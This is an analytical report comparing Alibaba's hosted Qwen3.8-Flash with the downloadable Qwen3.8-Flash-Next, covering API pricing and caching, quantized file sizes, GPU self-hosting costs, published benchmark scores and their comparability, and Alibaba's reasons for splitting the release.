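
On the evening of the announcement, Yicai reported a price of 1 yuan per million input tokens and 3 yuan per million output tokens. By early November 2026, Alibaba Cloud listed lower prices in Beijing, at 0.8 yuan for input and 2.7 yuan for output. AnotherWrapper's *GPT-5.5 Instant vs Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* (2026) gives the price abroad on 29 August as $0.15 for input and $0.47 for output. It attributes these prices to the downloadable model, but its source is Qwen Cloud's page for the hosted one.

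The November prices depend on where the customer allows Alibaba to run the model.

| Yuan per million tokens | Input | Cached input | Creating a cache on request | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing, or Global scope in other regions | 0.8 | 0.1 | 1.25 | 2.7 |
| Singapore, or EU, US or Hong Kong scope | 1.094 | 0.117 | 1.458 | 3.427 |

A Frankfurt customer with Global scope pays 27% less for input and 21% less for output than one who keeps processing inside the EU. Batch requests in Beijing are half price, at 0.4 yuan for input and 1.35 yuan for output. These are list prices, and Alibaba Cloud advertises discounts separately.

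At the dollar price, the longest prompt the hosted model accepts costs about 15 cents. Web search can cost more than the text. One search costs the same as 67,000 input tokens in Singapore and 5,000 in Beijing.

Output tokens cost about three times as much as input tokens, so longer reasoning makes an answer more expensive. Turning down the reasoning effort doesn't always save money. Qwen warns on the model card, which Unsloth reproduces, that in agent tasks with many turns, less reasoning can lead to mistakes and retries that use more tokens overall.

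At least one outside host charges almost the same for the downloadable model. Featherless' *Qwen/Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* (2026) lists $0.15 for input, $0.03 for cached input and $0.50 for output, with a context window of only 32,000 tokens.

### How caching lowers the bill

An agent working through a task with many steps resends the whole conversation at each step, so most of its input is text that Alibaba has just processed. Alibaba charges much less for that text.

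OpenRouter's *Qwen* page for the hosted model gives an idea of how much this matters. OpenRouter relays requests to Alibaba at $0.15 per million tokens of new input and $0.016 per million of cached input. On the busier of its two connections, 94.1% of the input came from the cache, so the average price per million input tokens, in dollars, was

$$0.941 \times 0.016 + 0.059 \times 0.15 \approx 0.024 .$$

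That is 16% of the list price. On the other connection, 92.4% came from the cache and the average was $0.0266.

If a developer asks 50 questions about a 100,000-token codebase and gets 1,000-token answers, the 5 million input tokens cost $0.75 without caching and the answers cost about $0.02. If the codebase is read from the cache for every request after the first, the input costs $0.09, and the whole session costs $0.12 instead of $0.77.

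Customers who mark text for caching themselves pay extra the first time. In Beijing, they pay 1.25 yuan per million tokens for the first use, instead of 0.8, and 0.1 for each reuse. Marking text saves money over no caching from the second request onward, as long as that request arrives before the cache expires. Automatic caching has the same reuse price and no creation fee, so marking text is worthwhile only when the automatic cache would miss it.

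Judging by the cache prices, Alibaba may have first charged $0.16 abroad and then cut the price to $0.15. In Beijing, reading a cache costs exactly 0.1 times the launch price of 1 yuan, and creating one costs 1.25 times that price. OpenRouter's prices of $0.016 for reading a cache and $0.20 for creating one are the same multiples of $0.16.

### File sizes and what compression costs

At 2 bytes each, the downloadable model's 180 billion weights take up 360 GB. Several compressed versions are much smaller.

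| Version | Size | Precision of the n-gram table |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 16-bit | 360 GB | 16 bits |
| mbehr90, 8-bit | 237 GB | 16 bits |
| Qwen, FP8 | 186 GB | 8 bits |
| RadixArk, 4-bit | 135 GB | 8 bits |
| Unsloth, 4-bit | 111 GB | at least 4 bits |
| Unsloth, smallest | 72.5 GB | at least 4 bits |

The number of bits in a version's name refers mainly to the experts. vLLM's guide to running the model, *Qwen/Qwen3.8-Flash-Next*, lists AMD's 4-bit version at 182 GB, only slightly smaller than Qwen's 8-bit one. AMD compressed the experts, but the size suggests it left the n-gram table at 16 bits.

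Careful compression to 4 bits seems to do little harm. In NVIDIA's tests, its own 4-bit version scored higher than Qwen's FP8 version on five of nine benchmarks and at most 0.7 points lower on the other four. *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next-fp8*, by the independent developer mbehr90, reports the same pattern on 200 grade-school mathematics problems. The original got 95.0% right, mbehr90's 8-bit version 96.5% and a 4-bit version 96.0%, differences within the margin of error.

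Short tests like this can miss differences in output length that appear in longer work. RadixArk (2026), the company behind the 4-bit version that LMSYS announced, notes that its version tends to write more than the original in long agent tasks. If a compressed model uses 10% more tokens on a job, it has to generate them about 10% faster to finish in the same time.

The smallest versions lose much more. Unsloth measured how often each compressed version's top choice for the next token matches the original's. Its 72.5 GB version matches 77% of the time, the 90 GB version 88% and the 111 GB version 92%. Extra memory adds little beyond that, since the 188 GB version reaches only 94%. A different top choice may be equally good, so these figures don't directly measure wrong answers. Still, the 111 GB version looks like a better choice than the smallest for anyone with enough memory.

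### Fitting the model on GPUs

Nvidia's H100 has 80 GB of memory, its H200 has 141 GB and its GB300 has 288 GB. The 16-bit version therefore needs at least two GB300s, and vLLM's developers measured about 190 gibibytes (GiB) in use on each, including working space. The FP8 version fits on one GB300, but the developers recommend four for a busy service.

On older hardware, the n-gram table can determine whether the model fits in GPU memory. At 16 bits, the table takes up 95.4 GiB, which is more than a single H100 can hold. According to vLLM's guide, the program runs out of memory at startup on four H100s if the table has to stay on the GPUs.

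The table can sit in the computer's ordinary memory instead, because the program can determine in advance which rows it needs, and those rows total only 5,120 bytes per token at 16 bits. At 540 tokens per second, the model would fetch about 2.8 megabytes per second from the table, which a home internet connection could carry. But the model also uses about 2.6 billion expert weights for each token, or 5.2 GB at 16 bits, which is about a million times as much data. It chooses the experts layer by layer, so a program can't fetch them ahead of time in the same way.

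LMSYS tested moving the table, using SGLang on four H200s. This reduced the weights on each GPU from 83.91 to 60.45 GiB and freed 93.8 GiB in total, almost exactly the size of the table. Speed changed by an average of 0.07% with one, two and four requests at a time, and four test prompts produced the same tokens as before. The test stopped at four simultaneous requests, so it doesn't rule out a slowdown on a heavily loaded server.

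The developer mbehr90 used the same method to run the 237 GB version on four H100s, with the context limited to 8,192 tokens. Another 4-bit version needs about 130 GB of GPU memory and at least 51 GB of ordinary memory for each running copy, according to NVIDIA's developer guide. vLLM moves the table by default.

Home users can even leave the table on disk. *How to Run Qwen3.8-Flash-Next Locally*, a page that accompanies another set of compressed copies, describes an 85 GB version running at 36 tokens per second on a MacBook with 64 GB of memory. The model fits because 39 GB of the file stays on disk. Unsloth recommends at least 75 GB of memory to run its smallest version without this method.

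### One user on four GPUs

The price of self-hosting depends on how many tokens the hardware produces:

$$\text{cost per million tokens} = \frac{\text{hardware cost per hour}}{\text{millions of tokens per hour}} .$$

LMSYS reached 540 tokens per second for a single request, using a 4-bit version on four Nvidia B200 GPUs. That is 1.94 million tokens an hour, which would cost about $0.91 at Alibaba's output price.

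Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* gives a median rent of $7.99 an hour for a B200 in November 2026, or $31.96 for four. At that rent, each million tokens of output costs $16.44, about 35 times Alibaba's price. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) reports a rent of $9.52 for 28 November, which raises the ratio to about 42.

This comparison leaves out Alibaba's charge for input tokens. A customer would have to send about 207 million new input tokens every hour to make up the difference, which is very unlikely for a single user.

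Cheaper hardware narrows the gap, but one user still saves little. Unsloth reports up to 170 tokens per second on one Nvidia RTX PRO 6000, a workstation GPU. Alibaba would charge 29 cents for an hour of output at that speed. Running nonstop for a year, the card would replace only about $2,500 of hosted output, before subtracting the cost of electricity. The MacBook produces about 6 cents' worth an hour. Someone who already owns such a machine may still enjoy running the model on it, but buying one to save on API fees makes little sense.

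### Many users on one GPU

Processing one request at a time leaves most of a GPU's computing capacity unused. To produce a token, the GPU has to read billions of weights from its memory, and it can use many of those weights for several requests at once. Serving programs therefore process requests in batches. Each user gets tokens somewhat more slowly, but the GPU produces far more tokens per second in total.

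SemiAnalysis measures this trade-off in its InferenceX benchmarking project. The test replays the structure of real coding-agent sessions, so the conversations grow with each turn and most of the input comes from the cache. SemiAnalysis' *Running Qwen3.8-Flash-Next on B300* reports 72,091 tokens per second on each B300, Nvidia's successor to the B200, when each user receives 100 tokens per second. At 150 tokens per second per user, throughput per B300 falls to 47,295. SemiAnalysis' comparison with the H100 reports 81,505 at 71 per user.

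These totals include input tokens, so they can't be multiplied by Alibaba's output price. SemiAnalysis' *Fastest GPU for Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* gives its costs per million total tokens. At the setting where each user receives 71 tokens per second, about 16 users together receive at most 1,136 output tokens per second, which is about 1.4% of the total. The rest is input.

If the share of cached input is the same as on OpenRouter's busier connection, Alibaba's average price for this mix, in dollars per million tokens, is

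$$0.014 \times 0.47 + 0.986 \times 0.024 \approx 0.030 .$$

One B300 processes 293 million tokens an hour at 71 tokens per second per user, slightly faster than the 68 OpenRouter measures for the hosted model. Alibaba would charge about $8.87 for those tokens. The same calculation for the two older GPUs uses SemiAnalysis's costs for 74 tokens per second per user.

| GPU | Tokens per hour | Price from Alibaba | Owner's cost per hour | Median rent per hour |
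|---|---|---|---|---|
| B300 | 293 million | $8.87 | $2.26 | $9.32 |
| H200 | 55 million | $1.68 | $1.22 | $4.61 |
| H100 | 18 million | $0.54 | $1.17 | $3.92 |

The owner's cost is SemiAnalysis' estimate, in *Qwen 3.8 Flash Next 176B-A6B*, for a very large cloud company that owns its GPUs. The rents are Sarı's medians for on-demand use, which requires no long-term commitment.

Renting a B300 on demand nearly breaks even, but only at full load. Renting an H200 costs almost three times as much as using Alibaba's service, and even the cheapest H200 in Sarı's index, at $2.09 an hour, costs more than buying the same tokens from Alibaba. A company would lose money running H100s even if it owned them. Part of the B300's advantage comes from running a 4-bit version in a format that the older GPUs don't support, so SemiAnalysis tested the older GPUs with 8-bit weights.

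The B300 result depends heavily on the share of cached input, which SemiAnalysis doesn't state for its test. Alibaba would charge about $7.30 for the same hour of work if 98% of input were cached, and about $12.40 at 85%, which would make renting on demand cheaper. The tests date from 27 August, the day after the model's release, and SemiAnalysis expects speeds to change as the serving software matures.

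Caching matters less when each request contains new text, as in a service that summarises incoming documents. vLLM's guide covers such a case on one MI355X, a recent AMD GPU, using random prompts of about 8,000 tokens and answers of about 1,000. With 32 requests at a time, the GPU generated 1,282 tokens per second. In an hour, that comes to 4.6 million output tokens and about 37 million input tokens, which would cost $7.71 from Alibaba. With eight requests at a time, the GPU processes fewer tokens in an hour, and Alibaba would charge $4.51 for them.

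Sarı's index doesn't cover the MI355X. An older AMD GPU, the MI300X, rents for a median of $2.92 an hour, so an MI355X could plausibly cost less than $7.71 an hour. Self-hosting therefore looks more promising for a steady flow of new documents than for coding agents, whose repeated input Alibaba steeply discounts.

### How busy a server has to be

Customers who commit to a longer rental pay much less. Sarı puts the median reserved price of a B300 at $5.02 an hour. At that price, self-hosting the coding-agent workload costs less than using the hosted model if the GPU averages more than about 57% of full load over day and night, which takes roughly nine agents working around the clock.

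A team that uses the server only during a 40-hour week reaches at most 24% of full load, but it also pays for the reserved GPU at night and on weekends. If it rented on demand for only its working hours, it would pay $9.32 for work that costs about $8.87 from Alibaba. A cloud company with SemiAnalysis's estimated costs would break even at about 25% of full load.

A reserved B300 costs about $3,700 a month. A company that pays Alibaba less than that can't save money by reserving one, however efficiently it uses the GPU. For the coding-agent workload, $3,700 buys about 120 billion tokens from Alibaba, nearly all of them cached input.

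Actual costs are likely to be higher. Sarı's prices don't account for differences in storage, networking or the number of GPUs a customer has to rent together, and a self-hosted service needs staff to maintain it. A second server for outages would double the rent. Selling access to the model when the server is idle would require a separate agreement under the licence.

GPUs may also be hard to find. In early November, only 10% of the B300 listings in Sarı's index were confirmed available. Interruptible rentals of the newest GPUs cost about 46% less than on-demand ones, but the provider can take the GPU back at any time, so these rentals suit batch work better than a live service.

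Recent price changes have favoured the hosted model. The median on-demand rent for the newest group of GPUs in Sarı's index rose from $2.12 an hour in October 2024 to $5.45 in November 2026, partly because newer GPUs joined the listings. *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) reports that token prices and GPU rents moved in opposite directions during 2026. Alibaba's price cut in Beijing fits that pattern.

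An organisation may still decide that privacy, offline use, fine-tuning or a version that never changes is worth the higher price of self-hosting.

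## What the published test results cover

Nearly all the published scores are for the open-weight model. Qwen tested the post-trained model on 22 benchmarks and published the results on the model card, which Unsloth reproduces. Alibaba does not appear to have published any score for the hosted model alone. Outside testers have run one model or the other, but apparently nobody has run both under the same conditions.

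### One set of scores under two names

On the evening of the release, iFeng reported that "Qwen3.8-Flash" led Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 by 9.1 points on the coding test SWE-bench Pro, 22.5 on AndroidWorld, 25.1 on MathVision and 31.5 on ERQA, a test of reasoning about physical situations. The scores on the model card for Qwen3.8-Flash-Next put that model ahead of Claude Opus 4.6 by exactly the same margins, so iFeng was describing the downloadable model's results.

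iFeng also wrote that the model came close to the newer Claude Opus 4.8. The card has no scores for Opus 4.8, so readers can't check that comparison there. The evaluation section of *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* doesn't help either, because it covers only base models.

### Qwen's own results

The card compares the downloadable model with up to four others: Qwen3.8-27B, Qwen3.7-Plus, DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731 and Claude Opus 4.6 at its highest effort setting. A dash means Qwen gives no score.

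| Test | What the model has to do | Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | Fix real problems in existing software | 62.5 | 61.7 | 56.0 | 53.4 |
| DeepSWE 1.1 | Complete software tasks from start to finish | 58.7 | 42.2 | 54.4 | – |
| NL2Repo-Bench | Write a whole code repository | 48.1 | 42.3 | 54.2 | 47.6 |
| Toolathlon Verified | Choose and use several tools in the right order | 73.5 | 67.1 | 70.3 | – |
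| CoWorkBench | Carry out long office tasks | 73.9 | 70.7 | 45.1 | 68.2 |
| Agents' Last Exam | Solve very hard agent tasks at the first attempt | 24.3 | 20.4 | 25.2 | – |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Answer expert-level academic questions | 35.9 | 30.8 | 33.8 | 40.0 |
| AndroidWorld | Operate an Android phone | 84.5 | 81.9 | – | 62.0 |
| OSWorld 2.0, fully completed | Operate a desktop computer | 19.4 | 19.4 | – | – |
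| OSWorld 2.0, with partial credit | The same tasks | 52.3 | 48.0 | – | – |
| MathVision, no code | Solve mathematics problems with pictures | 90.6 | 90.0 | – | 65.5 |
| MathVision, with a code interpreter | The same problems | 95.7 | 94.6 | – | – |

The open-weight model has the best score on most of the 22 tests. It scored lower than DeepSeek's model on NL2Repo-Bench and Agents' Last Exam, and lower than Opus 4.6 on Humanity's Last Exam. Qwen3.7-Plus beat it by 1.2 points at reading scientific charts without a code interpreter. SemiAnalysis lists the open-weight model's score on Agents' Last Exam as 25.2, but that is the DeepSeek model's score.

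The improvement over Qwen3.7-Plus is largest in agent work, where a model has to take many steps and use tools. Scores rose from 16.5 for Qwen3.7-Plus to 58.7 for the new model on DeepSWE, and from 27.6 to 55.7 on JobBench, a test of professional tasks. The base versions of the two models score about the same, so post-training probably accounts for most of this difference.

The OSWorld result, for example, depends heavily on the scoring method. The model gets about half the available marks with partial credit, but it fully completes fewer than one task in five. The full-completion rate is more relevant for someone who wants an agent to finish desktop jobs unattended.

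### How fair the comparisons are

The 9.1-point lead over Opus 4.6 on SWE-bench Pro comes from scores on two versions of the benchmark. Qwen corrected faulty tasks and ran its own models and DeepSeek's on the corrected version, but used the officially published score for Opus 4.6. If some of the faulty tasks were impossible to solve, Opus 4.6 would also score higher on the corrected version, so the real lead may be smaller. Qwen doesn't say how many tasks it changed.

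Coding scores also depend on the harness, the program that gives a model its tools and carries out its actions. For DeepSWE, Qwen tried two harnesses, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent, and reported the higher score. The downloadable model's 58.7 came from mini-SWE-agent, so people who use it with Claude Code should expect a lower score. On SWE-bench Pro, Qwen used Claude Code for every model it ran.

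CoWorkBench and RecreationBench are Qwen's own benchmarks. In RecreationBench, a model has to rebuild an application. Outsiders have less chance to check results on a developer's own benchmarks, and the developer may have trained its model with those tests in mind. The 28.8-point lead over DeepSeek on CoWorkBench is much larger than the 3.2-point lead on Toolathlon.

On MathVision, Qwen gave competing models an advantage. It tested its own model with one fixed prompt but tested the others with and without a particular answer format and kept the better result.

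Opus 4.6 was already an old model to compare against in August. Arena, a company that ranks models using people's votes and real tasks, had added Opus 4.7 to its leaderboards by April, Opus 4.8 in June and Opus 5 in July, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*. The DeepSeek model was more current, at less than a month old. Arena added a successor, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, on 10 September, and added GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon the same month. Alibaba has since launched Qwen4 Max, according to Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 Max (0902)*. The card therefore shows how the model compared with a few selected competitors in August, and the scores in bold are no longer the best available.

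### Independent tests of the downloadable model

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, combines ten tests into an Intelligence Index. On version 4.3 of the index, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next scores 40 and Claude Sonnet 5, released in June 2026, scores 32, according to the company's *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next vs. Claude Sonnet 5 (Adaptive Reasoning, High Effort)*. The downloadable version of Qwen3.8-Max, which has 13 times as many weights as Flash-Next, also scores 40, according to *Qwen3.8 2.4T A95B vs. Claude Sonnet 5 (Adaptive Reasoning, High Effort)*.

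| Test | Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | Qwen3.8-Max, downloadable | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index 4.3 | 40 | 40 | 32 |
| AA-Briefcase (office work, rating) | 1587 | 1439 | 1178 |
| AutomationBench-AA (business software) | 56% | 57% | 32% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (command line) | 25% | 11% | 5% |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 51% | 54% | 54% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 38% | 42% | 36% |
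| CritPt (physics) | 11% | 20% | 15% |
| AA-Omniscience (factual knowledge) | −10 | 4 | −4 |

The smaller model matches Max overall because it is better at office and command-line work, which makes up for weaker physics and factual knowledge. AA-Omniscience rewards right answers, penalises wrong ones and allows a model to decline. A score below zero means the model gave more wrong answers than right ones.

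These results support Qwen's description of the model as a strong agent. On the same version of the index, Qwen3.8-27B scores 34 and the best DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731 model scores 35, according to Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 27B vs DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731*. The three models rank in the same order in most of Qwen's own tests. But the downloadable model averages 108,000 output tokens per task, compared with 44,000 for Sonnet 5.

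Index scores are comparable only within one version of the index. Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 27B vs DeepSeek V4 Flash 0420* lists Qwen3.8-27B at 52 on version 4.1.1, and Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 27B* now lists the same model at 20. The score fell because Artificial Analysis changed the tests.

Arena tests models on work its users bring. traeai's *Dive into the Agent Arena leaderboard for more information* reproduces Arena's results from 31 August, which cover more than 8,700 sessions. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next ranked seventh among open models and 24th overall, with a "net improvement" of 2.4%. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was one place ahead of it among open models, at 3%, but ranks below it on the Intelligence Index.

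Arena's total is close to the plain average of five signals. The model gained 12.3% on confirmed success and 2.9% on recovering from failed commands. It lost 1.6% on praise versus complaints and 1.1% on steerability, which then measured whether a model fixed a mistake after the user corrected it. Arena found no problem with invented tools. So the positive total comes almost entirely from finishing tasks, and users were slightly less pleased with the model than its success rate suggests. Arena changed how it calculates steerability in September and command-line reliability in October, so the August numbers aren't comparable with newer ones.

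NVIDIA also tested 8-bit and 4-bit versions of the downloadable weights at the highest reasoning effort. Its results on three tests are very close to Qwen's.

| Test | Qwen | NVIDIA, 8-bit | NVIDIA, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 91.7 | 92.0 | 91.5 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 35.9 | 34.7 | 35.4 |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 81.3 | 80.5 | 81.0 |

NVIDIA worked with Alibaba's partners on software for the model, so it isn't a fully neutral tester. But its runs are good evidence that people who download the weights get the model Qwen described, at least on questions that need no tools. The runs don't confirm the agent scores, which depend much more on the harness.

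### What is known about the hosted model's performance

The clearest independent test of the hosted model is NC-Bench's *Qwen 3.8 Flash (Reasoning)*, from a benchmark for software that helps novelists. It lists the model as "qwen/qwen3.8-flash" with a million-token context. The model scored 100% on extracting details from a text and 98.8% on making specified changes, such as renaming a character.

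Qwen3.8-Flash was much better at finding contradictions than at recognising when there were none. It scored 96.9% on an NC-Bench test that asks for contradictions between a story and the author's notes. On a companion test, whose stories contain no contradictions, it scored only 50.5% because it kept reporting errors that didn't exist. It scored 25% or less in four of that test's eight set-ups. NC-Bench does not appear to have run the downloadable model, so it is impossible to tell whether the weights or Alibaba's service cause these false reports.

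The Artificial Analysis scores carry the downloadable model's name, but they may come from Alibaba's servers too. Artificial Analysis lists prices of $0.15 for input, $0.47 for output and $0.016 for cached input. The cached price matches Alibaba's on OpenRouter. The outside host FlexAI charges the same for input and output but $0.0225 for cached input, according to LLM Reference. This suggests that Artificial Analysis used Alibaba's service, or at least copied Alibaba's price. However, Artificial Analysis lists a context window of 256,000 tokens, which fits the downloadable model.

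If Artificial Analysis did test the hosted model, that model scored 38% on Humanity's Last Exam, while the downloaded weights scored between 34.7% and 35.9% in runs by Qwen and NVIDIA. The comparison is rough because the testers may have used different questions and graders, so a gap of two or three points is weak evidence of a difference between the weights. Other tests with similar names can't be used to compare the two models. For example, NVIDIA reports 16.3% on SciCode and Artificial Analysis reports 51%, probably because one counts whole problems and the other counts the steps within them.

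Some evaluators treat a hosted Flash model as the same as its open counterpart. Epoch AI's *Qwen 3.5 Flash (hosted 35B-A3B)*, for example, names an earlier hosted model after the open-weight model behind it. By contrast, Artificial Analysis gives the downloadable and hosted versions of Qwen3.8-Max separate entries, as its *Qwen3.8 2.4T A95B* shows. Separate entries are safer because a shared name hides any difference in test results between the two versions.

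On short tasks without tools, the hosted and downloadable models probably perform about equally well, because their weights may well be identical. There is much less reason to expect equal scores on long texts or with built-in tools switched on.

### How identical weights can give different scores

A benchmark score belongs to a whole set-up, and the weights are only one part of it.

Numerical precision probably matters little, except in heavily compressed copies like the 72.5 GB one Willison tried. In NVIDIA's tests, the 4-bit version beat the 8-bit one by 2.5 points on SciCode and 2.2 on a long-context test. Compression is unlikely to improve a model, so gaps of this size are more likely due to chance. A two-point difference between the hosted and downloadable models is therefore weak evidence that one is better.

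YaRN also affects short prompts, so if Alibaba leaves it on for every request, the hosted model could do slightly worse on ordinary benchmarks than a private copy without it.

Reasoning effort probably has a larger effect. The downloadable model uses the highest of its three levels by default, but a tester who relies on a service's default may be comparing the two models at different levels. Length limits can also affect scores. In tests by Artificial Analysis, the model averaged 72,000 reasoning tokens per task, so a server that stops it early will make it fail some tasks it would otherwise have solved.

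Sampling settings control how randomly the model picks each token. With reasoning on, Qwen recommends a temperature of 1.0 and no penalty for repeating words. With reasoning off, it recommends a temperature of 0.7 and a presence penalty of 1.5, which discourages the model from reusing tokens. Qwen warns that a high penalty can make the model mix languages and perform slightly worse.

System prompts are instructions that a service or harness puts before the user's text. They can change an answer's length, format and caution, and an automatic grader may reject a correct answer in the wrong format. Alibaba could add a system prompt without showing it to the customer. Its content filter can also block a question, which a benchmark would count as a failure.

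Tools can affect scores more than all of these. A code interpreter raised the downloadable model's MathVision score from 90.6 to 95.7, cutting its errors by more than half, but lowered Qwen3.7-Plus's score from 90.3 to 88.7. With web search, a model may also find the answers online. In NL2Repo-Bench, Qwen blocked commands that would have let models download the repository they were supposed to write. A test of the hosted model with search on would need similar protection.

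### A test that would separate the causes

A good test would start by comparing the two models' choices of single tokens, because small differences are easier to detect there than in benchmark scores. The tester would need a private copy of the 16-bit weights and access to Alibaba's API. They would turn off reasoning and built-in tools on both sides and set the temperature to 1.0 with no sampling filters, if the API allows it.

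The tester writes a few hundred prompts that have many possible one-word answers, such as a request to name a city. For each prompt, the private copy gives the exact probability of every possible first token. The tester then sends the prompt to the hosted model 2,000 times and counts the answers. If the private copy gives a token a probability of 30%, the hosted model should produce it about 600 times, usually within 40 of that. At Alibaba's prices, 2,000 short requests cost a cent or two.

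Next, the tester repeats the calculation on the private copy with one change at a time, to learn what each possible cause looks like.

| Possible cause | Change to the private copy | Sign that it explains the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | Use the 8-bit and 4-bit versions | One version matches the hosted model's counts better |
| YaRN | Switch it on with factors of 2 and 4 | The copy with YaRN on matches better, even on short prompts |
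| Sampling | Vary the temperature and penalties | One setting removes the difference on every prompt |
| Hidden system prompt | Add typical instructions | Alibaba bills for more input tokens than the visible prompt contains |

If one of these versions matches the hosted model on all the prompts, identical weights would be the simplest explanation. If none comes close, Alibaba has probably changed the weights, although an unbilled hidden prompt could have the same effect. The prompts should cover many subjects and languages, since light extra training might affect only a few of them. Some should exceed 262,144 tokens, because extra training on long texts would show up first in prompts of that length.

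A second stage would test whether any difference matters in practice. Both models would answer the same benchmark questions many times, with the same harness, prompt, reasoning effort and length limits. This takes far more attempts than most published tests use. If each model gets about 60% right, a tester needs up to 9,400 attempts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a two-point difference at the usual 5% significance level. The tester should alternate between the models over a few days, since Alibaba can update the hosted one at any time. Switching on the built-in tools only after these runs would show how much the tools add.

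## Why Alibaba split the release

Alibaba has said why it published its Qwen4 preview early and who its hosted service is for, but it does not appear to have explained why the download's licence is so restrictive. Selling a hosted version of a downloadable model was already routine for Qwen by August 2026. This release differed in that the download previewed the next generation and rivals needed permission to sell access to it. Preparing outside software for Qwen4 is a good explanation for the early preview. The most likely explanation for the licence is that Alibaba wanted to protect its own services.

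### What Alibaba has said

Qwen said the early release would help developers prepare for the Qwen4 family, TechNode reported on the day of the release. On the model card, Qwen says that developers keep making models larger and context windows longer, and that the question is now also "how efficiently we can do so". It presents the new architecture as a step toward greater efficiency.

Qwen may also have wanted feedback. On its GitHub page, Qwen invites users to post questions and ideas, and says community feedback shaped Qwen3.6. But there was little time for feedback to change Qwen4's design. Alibaba launched the first Qwen4 model on 16 November, 82 days after the preview, compared with 158 days between Qwen3-Next and Qwen3.5. Training a very large model can take months, so Qwen had probably settled the main design by late August. Bug reports and complaints could still have helped with post-training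 and the software that runs the model.

Alibaba promotes the hosted models as a convenience for customers who would rather not run servers. In its card for an earlier model, reproduced in DeepInfra's *Qwen3.5-35B-A3B*, Qwen recommends Alibaba's service to people who want "managed, scalable inference without infrastructure maintenance".

These statements explain why someone might want each model, but not why Alibaba gave the two models different names or restricted one of them. Explanations for those choices are inferences from what Alibaba did before and after the release.

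### Earlier pairs of models

Qwen had already released two pairs of this kind in 2026. On the Qwen3.5-35B-A3B card, it calls Qwen3.5-Flash "the hosted version corresponding to Qwen3.5-35B-A3B" and lists the same two extras as on the August card. In April, Alibaba Cloud introduced Qwen3.6-35B-A3B as a download and Qwen3.6-Flash as its API version. Qwen promises the same hosted extras on the Qwen3.8-27B card as on the Flash cards.

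Qwen had also released the weights first in earlier launches. In its April announcement, it offered the weights for download and listed the Flash API as "coming soon", much as it did in August. In February, Qwen published the Qwen3.5-35B-A3B weights on the 24th, and Epoch AI dates the hosted version to the 25th.

Alibaba also seems to reuse one service design for successive models. Qwen Cloud's *qwen3.5 flash* lists the same input limits that Qwen3.8-Flash has, about 992,000 tokens without thinking and 984,000 with it. The newer model can write answers twice as long and reason for about three times as many tokens, but the service is otherwise similar.

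| Weights published | Downloadable model | Hosted model | Licence for the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 February 2026 | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | Qwen3.5-Flash | Apache 2.0 |
| 16 April 2026 | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Qwen3.6-Flash | "Fully open-source", according to Alibaba |
| 12 August 2026 | Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B | Qwen3.8-Max | Separate licence needed by some larger companies |
| 26 August 2026 | Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | Qwen3.8-Flash | Separate licence needed by some companies of any size |
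| Not published | None | Qwen4-Max | None |
| 4 December 2026 | Qwen4-35B-A3B | Qwen4-35B-A3B | Apache 2.0 |

Alibaba's split in August was deliberate in the sense that the company followed an established practice, so it doesn't need an explanation specific to that month.

Qwen3.5-Flash was the hosted version "corresponding to" its download, while Qwen3.8-Flash is "the official version based on" its download. The new phrase could mean that Alibaba changed the hosted model more than before, or it could just reflect the download being a preview. A single phrase is weak evidence for either explanation.

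Alibaba held back more with Qwen3.8-Max than with Flash. The downloadable version of Max lacked image input and the million-token window. The Flash download kept image input, though removing it would have been an obvious way to push people towards the paid version.

### Qwen4 by December 2026

Alibaba has released Qwen4, but only part of the family is available to download. According to *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026), Alibaba launched the flagship, Qwen4-Max, on 16 November and kept its weights closed. The model has 2.4 trillion parameters and a million-token context window. Customers can use it through Alibaba's API and apps, including Qoder and QwenWork.

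Stan contrasts this with earlier Qwen flagships, whose weights Alibaba released. However, Qwen says on GitHub that Qwen3.8 brought a Max-class model to open release "for the first time", so Alibaba returned to its usual practice for Max models when it kept Qwen4-Max closed. Alibaba had released the Qwen3.8-Max weights within nine days of that model's launch, but eighteen days after Qwen4-Max launched, news reports were still describing a much smaller model as the first open Qwen4.

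That model is Qwen4-35B-A3B. Alibaba indicated at the November launch that it would open-source small and medium-sized Qwen4 models one after another, according to 钛媒体's *阿里正式发布Qwen4*. Alibaba published the first on 4 December.

Qwen4-35B-A3B keeps the main features of the August preview. TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026) describes a mix of sparse attention and linear attention, the family of methods that includes Gated DeltaNet. Kellogg's *Qwen4’s 35B is really about 55B* (2026) describes an n-gram table at layer 2 and four residual streams, both of which Flash-Next also has.

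| | Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | Qwen4-35B-A3B |
|---|---|---|
| Main network | 125 billion weights, 6 billion active | 35 billion weights, 3 billion active |
| N-gram table | 51 billion weights | 20.5 billion weights |
| Table rows read per token | 16 | 16 |
| Residual streams | 4 | 4 |
| Experts used per token in each layer | 10 of 512, plus 1 shared | 8 of 256, plus 1 shared |
| Native context window | 262,144 tokens | More than 1 million tokens |

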